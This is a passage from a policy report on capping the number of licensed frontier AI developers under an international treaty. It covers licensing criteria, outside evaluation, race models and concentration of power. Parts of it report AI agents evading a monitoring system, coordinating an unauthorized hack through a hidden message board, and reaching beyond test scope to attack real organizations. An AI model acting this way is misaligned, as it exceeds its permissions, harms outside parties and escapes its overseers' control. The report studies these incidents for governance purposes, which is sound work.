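Requiring a framework also doesn't stop a company from weakening it later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's framework. Nathan Calvin objected that it had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected to a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the release of its Mythos model. Anthropic would have met the loose set of criteria both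 before and after the changes. To prevent such weakening, a licensing body would have to set minimum content for frameworks and approve any revisions.

### Weight security and open models

Protecting the weights is the first criterion that clearly excludes anyone. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 are also available to download. Anyone can get these models' weights without stealing them, and revoking the companies' licenses would not take the models back.

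This criterion would affect China more than other countries. According to the newsletter article *The Gap Closes Again*, nine of the ten largest open-weight models are Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen models are among the main open ones. Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that the criterion had the same purpose as a rule admitting only democracies, although Nvidia and Mistral would fail it too.

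The treaty could soften the effect by applying the rule to licensed models rather than whole companies. OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models, and xAI those of older ones, though neither is generally considered an open-weight company. Alibaba and Mistral keep some of their models closed and could apply with one of those. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to give up open release, which has won them users around the world. Meta has a question mark in the table because it published the weights of its Llama models but has since moved toward keeping its best models closed.

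Developers that keep their weights secret still have to protect them from theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on weight security, but the company later delayed a training run partly to secure its weights better, so it evidently thought its defenses needed work. It is unconfirmed whether any closed developer could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Proving this in public would help thieves, so inspectors would have to check a developer's defenses in private and report only whether it passed.

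### Who lets evaluators in

Outside evaluation has grown quickly in 2026, mostly through METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Further evaluations of Google and Meta are unconfirmed, and one pilot does not amount to regular evaluation.

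In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Even when evaluators have access, other people may be unable to check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. With only the public version, a licensing body and China would both have to take METR's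 word for the result. International inspectors would therefore need to see the full evidence under secrecy rules, and Anthropic would have to trust inspectors from countries whose companies compete with it.

OpenAI also let two outside researchers, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, test the system that watches its AI agents for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week test. The two read the internal code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents using OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The researchers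 also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, and the test covered the system only as it stood on July 21.

OpenAI meets the evaluation criterion even though the evaluation went badly, because the middle set requires only regular evaluation by outsiders. It would not yet meet a stricter version that gave companies a deadline to fix the problems evaluators find and required the evaluators to confirm the fixes.

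### Whether anyone could rule out misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) comes closest to applying the strict criterion to a real company. Anthropic argued in August that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. One step in its argument was that the models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about.

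The three METR reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

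Whether Anthropic qualifies therefore depends on how the criterion is worded. It passes if an independent evaluator has to find that the risk is low, but fails if the evaluator has to find that serious misalignment can be ruled out. The second wording might leave no eligible licensees, yet negotiators might treat the two as equivalent.

The easier version would not last long without new evidence, because a finding that rests on a model's limited abilities expires when the developer trains a more capable one. A licensing body would therefore need a new finding for each major model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that a related risk,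 from AI that automates AI research, was very low. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The obstacle to the harder version may be the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but writes here for herself, also thinks it is premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" claims that companies do not yet state in a form anyone could check.

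A treaty that adopted the strict set today would probably in effect ban frontier development as long as researchers lacked such a method. Some campaigners would welcome that. Negotiators who chose the strict set should be open about this effect, because the governments of the leading developers would soon notice that no one could get a license and might leave the treaty.

Anthropic has a firm "No" in the table's last column because it wrote out an argument and let outsiders judge it. The other developers' question marks do not mean that they are doing better, and OpenAI's monitoring gaps give some reason to think it is doing worse.

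### The developers' safety records

None of the three sets of criteria includes whether a developer has caused harm, which might seem an obvious omission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it.

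Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, a Claude model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models.

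A rule against developers with serious incidents would exclude both companies and penalize them for searching for incidents, since a developer that had never searched its transcripts would have a clean record. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then searched a broader selection of 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The licensing body would learn more from how an applicant found, reported and fixed its incidents than from how many it had, and it could refuse a license to an applicant that had hidden incidents.

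### The list the White House drew up

The White House listed leading developers in September 2026, when it invited six companies to sign its Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the same six that pass the loose set.

The loose set and the White House list match partly by luck. Nvidia is probably included more for the chips it sells to the others than for its own models. Microsoft did not sign, though the Center for American Progress counts it as a frontier developer. If Huawei, ByteDance, Zhipu and Mistral turned out to have published frameworks, the loose set would grow to ten companies, but the White House list would stay at six because it included only American ones.

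The accord asks for more than the loose set does. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

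The outside auditor resembles the evaluation requirement in the middle set, but none of the layers concerns theft of the weights, an omission that suits a list that includes Nvidia. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They took on no legal duties, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu).

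Three of the six companies that joined the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so a company could join even if its controls had already failed. The accord shows which companies the American government considers worth inviting, and those companies would expect to be among the first licensees on any American list. It does not show that they would meet demanding entry criteria.

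### Which states could sponsor an applicant

Besides laws and inspectors, a sponsoring state would need access to computing power, nearly all of which is American or Chinese. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to August 2026 shows that the two countries account for almost all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The chart splits each model equally among the countries behind it and includes only models that Epoch AI has recorded, so it omits secret projects.

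Chip ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are outside the United States. A state that hosts an American company's data center might be able to inspect it without having any right to use the chips.

The loose set requires far less compute than these shares suggest. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at top speed. If it averages 40% of that, around 2,900 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about 145,000 chips. Many governments could rent 2,900 chips, so a state that wanted a license could create an applicant that qualified under the loose set within a year or so, though the applicant would still be far from the frontier. Under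 a cap, such applicants could take up places or demand something in return for withdrawing.

The European Union has the clearest legal powers, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. But Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list. Britain has experienced inspectors at its AI Security Institute, which carried out the test with the 43 runs, but Anthropic is an American company and took part by agreement. Britain could try to sponsor Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company controls the money and the chips.

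China requires developers of public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. This requirement, like the American reviews, covers release rather than training. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models, but no Korean model appears on Epoch AI's list. It is unconfirmed whether South Korea, China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates has enough inspectors to oversee a frontier developer. The smaller states might have a better chance if they applied together.

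The United States has the strongest applicants and considerable informal power over them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system, run without a statute or published rules. Other governments could see that Washington was able to stop a release, but they could not cite a law requiring it to do so.

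That discretion could also hurt an American applicant. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny than most developers, but if a treaty required applicants to have a sponsor, the administration could keep Anthropic from applying by declining to sponsor it.

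## How the number of developers changes the risk of catastrophe

Suppose three developers hold frontier licenses and two more qualify. Before the states argue about who deserves a license, they would want to know how much danger two extra licensees would add.

### Adding up independent risks

The simplest estimate treats every developer as a separate source of danger. If each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given month, and they all work for t months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

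1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Here 1 − p is the chance that one developer gets through one month safely, and there are n × t such months.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives numbers for the formula in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Its example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. If the government limited the risk each company could run, the chance might fall to around 40%. With three companies, that would be a risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The group chose these figures for illustration and is very unsure of the real ones.

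If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month for 18 months, the formula gives a total risk of 17% for one developer, 42% for three and 60% for five. The post does not specify how many months the 1% monthly risk lasts. Eighteen months with three companies roughly matches the 40% total, but the limit is meant to slow the companies down. If they took 30 months, the total risk for three companies would be 60%, the same as for five over 18 months, and each would have to keep its monthly risk to about 0.6% for the total to stay at 40%.

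The total risk of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the number of developers multiplied by each one's monthly risk and the number of months. Going from five developers to one therefore reduces the total risk about as much as keeping all five and cutting each one's monthly risk from 1% to 0.2%.

The formula also includes developers who do the dangerous work without a license. Suppose a fourth developer is refused a license and continues in secret, with a monthly risk of 3% because no inspector sees its mistakes. With three licensees at 1% each, the total risk is 66%. If the fourth developer had received a license and kept its monthly risk to 1%, the total would have been 52%. Refusing the license lowers the total to 42% only if the developer stops the work.

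### Failures with a common cause

Developers may not fail independently, because they hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar training methods. If they all relied on one alignment technique that failed above some level of capability, it would fail for all of them, and one developer would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

If half of each developer's 1% monthly risk came from causes that affect all developers at once, the total risk would be 30% with three developers and 42% with five. If all of it did, the total would be 17% with either one developer or five. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p is the same for all developers and equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the total for five developers is 42% rather than 60%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them poses any risk.

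The incidents of 2026 are evidence of both independent and shared risks. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different immediate causes, but both companies' models attacked real organizations during tests, which may reflect a weakness in how the whole industry trains its models. The true total risk is probably between the figure for independent risks and the figure for fully shared ones.

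### Why racing makes each developer less careful

The formula keeps p the same however many developers there are. In a race, p may rise with n, because a developer that takes time over safety can lose to one that doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how this could happen in a simple model:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, which the model draws at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
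2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

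The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case where nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than leaving the win to a rival, is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

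se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race will probably lose whatever it does, so its carelessness seldom makes a difference, while the gain from getting slightly ahead stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

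| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in all three cases, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that situation, at μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

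In the first case, safety depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 would be as careful as two with an enmity of 0.5, and both groups would take full precautions. A treaty that made licensees less afraid of one another's success could do as much good as a lower cap on their number, though a cap is much easier to specify in a treaty than a level of enmity.

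The model ends when one team wins, and the losers' carelessness harms nobody, but licensees would all be training dangerous models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to this situation. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win a large commercial prize. A company therefore keeps the whole private gain from speed but counts only its own share of the danger, and that share shrinks as more companies join.

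| Companies and rules | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 75% for three companies from the AI Futures Project's example and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so the table shows how competition might change an assumed risk but provides no new evidence about how large the risk is. In this version, the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from each company going faster. Gan also tried giving every company a fixed hazard of its own. Companies may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one company to five.

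### What rivals know about each other

Inspectors would learn how capable each licensee's models are, and the licensing body would have to decide whether to tell the other licensees. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. Once a team knows its own skill, the effect on safety of also learning its rivals' skill depends on the circumstances.

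*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the two-state model, so the better performer is no longer certain to win. Its chance of winning depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is, measured by a number m. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. A decisive race is usually more dangerous because giving up a little safety gives a state a much better chance of winning.

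In this model, when capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety sharply. Publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is very decisive, above about m = 6 in the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. They give the missile race of the 1950s as an example of what secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

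In a version of the model where the loser's carelessness can also contribute to the disaster, as it would among licensees, both states take fewer precautions because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This suggests that the original model underestimates the risk when several developers are active.

### Close rivals and laggards

Two regimes with three licensees each could carry quite different risks, depending partly on how far apart the licensees are in technical knowledge. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and choose when to deploy a technology. Waiting makes deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to go first. A state that is far behind usually holds back, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind is more dangerous, because cutting corners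 gives it a real chance of winning. If it catches up, the shared risk can fall. The pattern also holds with three states, where a three-way tie is safest if the states are very hostile and even older technology works fairly well.

Under a cap, the third license might therefore add less risk if it went to a developer as advanced as the first two than if it went to a desperate company six months behind. But that company could be even more dangerous without a license, because it would have the same motive to gamble and would not be inspected.

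The same model is also a reason to be careful with safety research, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk. States may start using it where they had held back. Similarly, licensees that had avoided a dangerous kind of training might start it after a partial fix.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

More developers could mean more danger even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each makes its own estimate of a project's value, and any of them can go ahead alone. Whether the project goes ahead then depends on the agent with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

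Suppose training a new kind of model has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each developer estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the training is worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 40% with three developers, 50% with four and 58% with five. Real developers also profit from going ahead, so their errors would probably lean toward optimism and the chances would be higher.

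The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that this assumes rather naive developers. A sensible developer would notice that its choice matters only if all the others have held back, which suggests that they think the project is bad. The post calculates how often such a developer should act on its own favorable judgment. Suppose the project is harmful and each developer judges correctly 75% of the time. The chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead is 76% if they are naive and about 43% if they are sensible, which is hardly different from the figure for three sensible developers. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would be only about 10%.

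The vote does better because no one can act alone. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recommends deferring to laws and other institutions that prevent people from acting alone. A licensing body could do this by requiring joint approval for any training run much larger than earlier ones. It would have to avoid giving every member a veto, though, because the most pessimistic member would then block some worthwhile projects.

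Another objection is that people who acted against the consensus have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a good reason not to apply this advice to ordinary research, but it is a weaker one for a training run that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, where being right most of the time isn't enough.

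### How several developers could be safer than one

Rivals can restrain each other if each has enough to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and two equally capable firms stay close to what safety research can support without a government forcing them to.

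This restraint depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The seemingly contrary warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from a model in which teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. Licensees would deal with one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably the better guide. A licensing body would do well to tell all licensees quickly when one breaks the rules, even if it keeps detailed capability scores to itself.

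A single developer has nobody to race against, so none of this makes two developers safer than one. The better arguments for having several are about finding mistakes. If a dangerous flaw appears in every developer's models and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing it, a single developer would miss it half the time, while three would all miss it one time in eight. Rivals also have the expertise to judge each other's safety claims and good reason to expose weak ones. The AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among possible auditors. Few outsiders would have comparable experience to judge a single developer's claims, and that developer might also abuse its power.

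But the three developers benefit from their different methods only if the one that finds the flaw tells the others in time. Different methods also bring different flaws, and one bad failure by any developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. The case for several developers is therefore much stronger if licensees must report dangerous findings to each other. Companies would resist sharing anything that helped improve a rival's models, so the rule would have to separate warnings from trade secrets.

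Enforced common standards deal with the race more directly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) asks why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't compete by neglecting safety. The likely answer is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and coordination can change the outcome. Liability would do less to prevent the worst AI catastrophes, because there might be no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

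In Gan's model, a standard that controls speed as well as safety spending reduces risk far more than one that only sets safety spending. Raising every company's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its compute reduces the risk for three racing companies from 75% to about 54%. The reduction is partly offset because the companies put all their remaining compute into capability research. If a common rule also controls speed, the risk falls to about 4%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Under the common rule, however, the dangerous period lasts nearly six years, and the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

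### Using the models to choose a number

The race models give negotiators fairly good reason to expect that an extra developer will add risk if developers are free to race. They are much less useful for choosing between, say, three licensees and five, because most of them have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states that its two-player model leaves out. In addition, no one can measure enmity or the decisiveness of the race well enough to put the right values into the formulas.

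The models also mostly describe unregulated developers, whereas licensees would be regulated. Gan's comparison of limiting the number of developers with limiting their speed is therefore more useful than any single percentage. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing freely and 47% with three under a common rule that delays them by at most a year. If negotiators could get only one of these limits, the rule on speed would be slightly better than removing a competitor, and they would not have to decide which one to remove.

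States could also derive each developer's limit from the total risk they are willing to accept. If the risks were independent, a limit of 10% over 18 months would allow a single developer about 0.6% a month, three developers about 0.2% each, and five about 0.12% each. The AI Futures Project instead suggests a limit for each company, such as 1% a month. Under that rule, going from three companies to five, with each at its limit, would raise the total risk over 18 months from 42% to 60%. A treaty should therefore set the total first and divide it among the licensees. Existing licensees would then have a reason to oppose newcomers, since every new license would shrink their allowance.

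Assessors cannot yet measure risk precisely enough to run such a scheme. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot assessment of four companies, contains no numerical risk estimates. An inspector today could not tell a licensee running a risk of 0.2% a month from one running 1%. If five licensees each ran the same monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be 17% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher rate.

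## Concentration of power and the choice of a cap

The race models mostly imply that having fewer developers is safer, because each additional one is another source of danger and gives the others another reason to hurry. But the models don't account for the power a few developers would have even if development went safely. If only three companies held frontier licenses, they and the governments behind them would control a technology that may soon do much of the world's skilled work.

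### What a small group could do with its licenses

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

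Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how having fewer developers can concentrate power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) Someone inside a company could train its models to be secretly loyal to one person. Rivals would be well placed to expose this, so discovery becomes less likely with each rival that a cap removes. A company without close competitors can also keep its best models to itself, because it doesn't need to sell them to stay in business.

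Customers would pay more under a tight cap. In the standard textbook model, companies compete by choosing how much to sell. If a service costs $10 to provide and demand falls steadily to zero as the price rises to $100, a monopolist charges $55, three companies charge about $33, and five charge $25. Most of the saving comes from the first few competitors, but licensees protected from newcomers might find it easy to keep prices high together.

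Fewer developers would probably try fewer ideas. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) advocates a single developer for the whole world, but concedes that a variety of research groups would likely make faster progress on safety. Outside researchers would need the licensees' permission to study the best models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) objects that a handful of private companies are already starting to decide who can work at the frontier, and proposes a well-funded research commons. Governments would have a similar problem. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* points out that if a model is secret, the only experts who know it well work for the company that officials are trying to regulate.

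Some concentration of power could happen without a cap. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) describes warnings from antitrust scholars, think tanks and economists that a few companies will take over the AI market, but disputes that the market naturally concentrates in this way. If the article is right, a cap would create a scarcity that competition would otherwise prevent.

### Zero licensees

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, would grant no frontier licenses for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.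 Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms. The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council that could admit other members.

The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project to continue development. The number of licensees might therefore eventually rise from zero to one.

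Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider the alternative worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. A halt would prevent that, but it would also protect the companies that own today's best models, which could keep selling them while newcomers were barred from training better ones.

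### One licensee

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block training runs above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else, and lower that threshold as algorithms improved. Scientists would work at a highly secure site cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and move to stronger ones only after showing that these were safe. All member states would share the benefits, but few people would take part in the most sensitive research. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to any of this.

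Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) revisits the idea of a joint project between governments. One note tentatively finds such a project feasible and includes a plain-English draft treaty, though Forethought presents it as unfinished work.

In 2024, Forethought analyzed whether the United States and its allies should merge their projects while China continued its own. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competition sometimes rewards the safer company. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and allow a pause at the critical moment, but it might also prompt China to merge its projects and speed up. A single project would have fewer places to attack and more government protection, though foreign spies would have a stronger reason to attack it.

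Forethought tentatively concludes that merging projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion depends partly on its view that misalignment has a less than 10% chance of causing doom. Someone who put the chance at 50% might reasonably prefer one project.

If China joined a treaty, it would have less reason to speed up in response to a merger that included it, which would weaken one argument against having a single developer. But a worldwide monopoly would have no foreign rival to keep it in check, so the argument about concentration of power would become stronger.

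### A few licensees

A cap of perhaps three to eight licensees seems to have no organized supporters and no detailed proposal. It appeals mainly as a compromise to people who think one developer would be too powerful and an unlimited number too dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues come close to proposing this when they allow for a version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Forethought suggests that, if there were several projects, a central body could approve any training of significantly more capable AI.

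The companies most likely to get licenses would also be the most comfortable with this arrangement, which is a good reason to ask anyone who proposes it to justify the number they chose.

### Many licensees

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends the opposite of a club. In its scenario, called Plan A, "dozens of companies globally" reach the frontier, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The plan works as follows:

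1. The United States and China locate existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* gives the project's estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. New chips go to the same kind of site.
2. The two governments set a common ceiling on how capable AI may become. They raise it together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts.
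3. Companies publish nearly all their research, including code and experiments. Model weights and some training data stay secret. Anyone can buy computing time in the research data centers and experiment on the newest models.
4. Companies that are behind use the published methods to catch up. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can check what they are doing.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible". The plan also aims to remove the reason to race. A company might develop models that reason in a form humans can't read, even if it considers this dangerous, because a competitor might do it first. If publication let everyone copy the method at once, the company would take the risk without gaining an advantage. Publication would also let outside scientists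 check a company's safety claims.

Openness also helps cheats. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers were confined to sealed sites. The plan accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington would probably refuse to give Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan also lacks a procedure for settling disputes between governments. Friedman reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate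 a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

Plan A is weak evidence for admitting dozens of developers to an ordinary licensing regime. Developers under Plan A have little to gain from racing because they share their research and face a common ceiling. Without those two rules, the same number of companies would be much more dangerous.

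### Whether licensing would only protect the leaders

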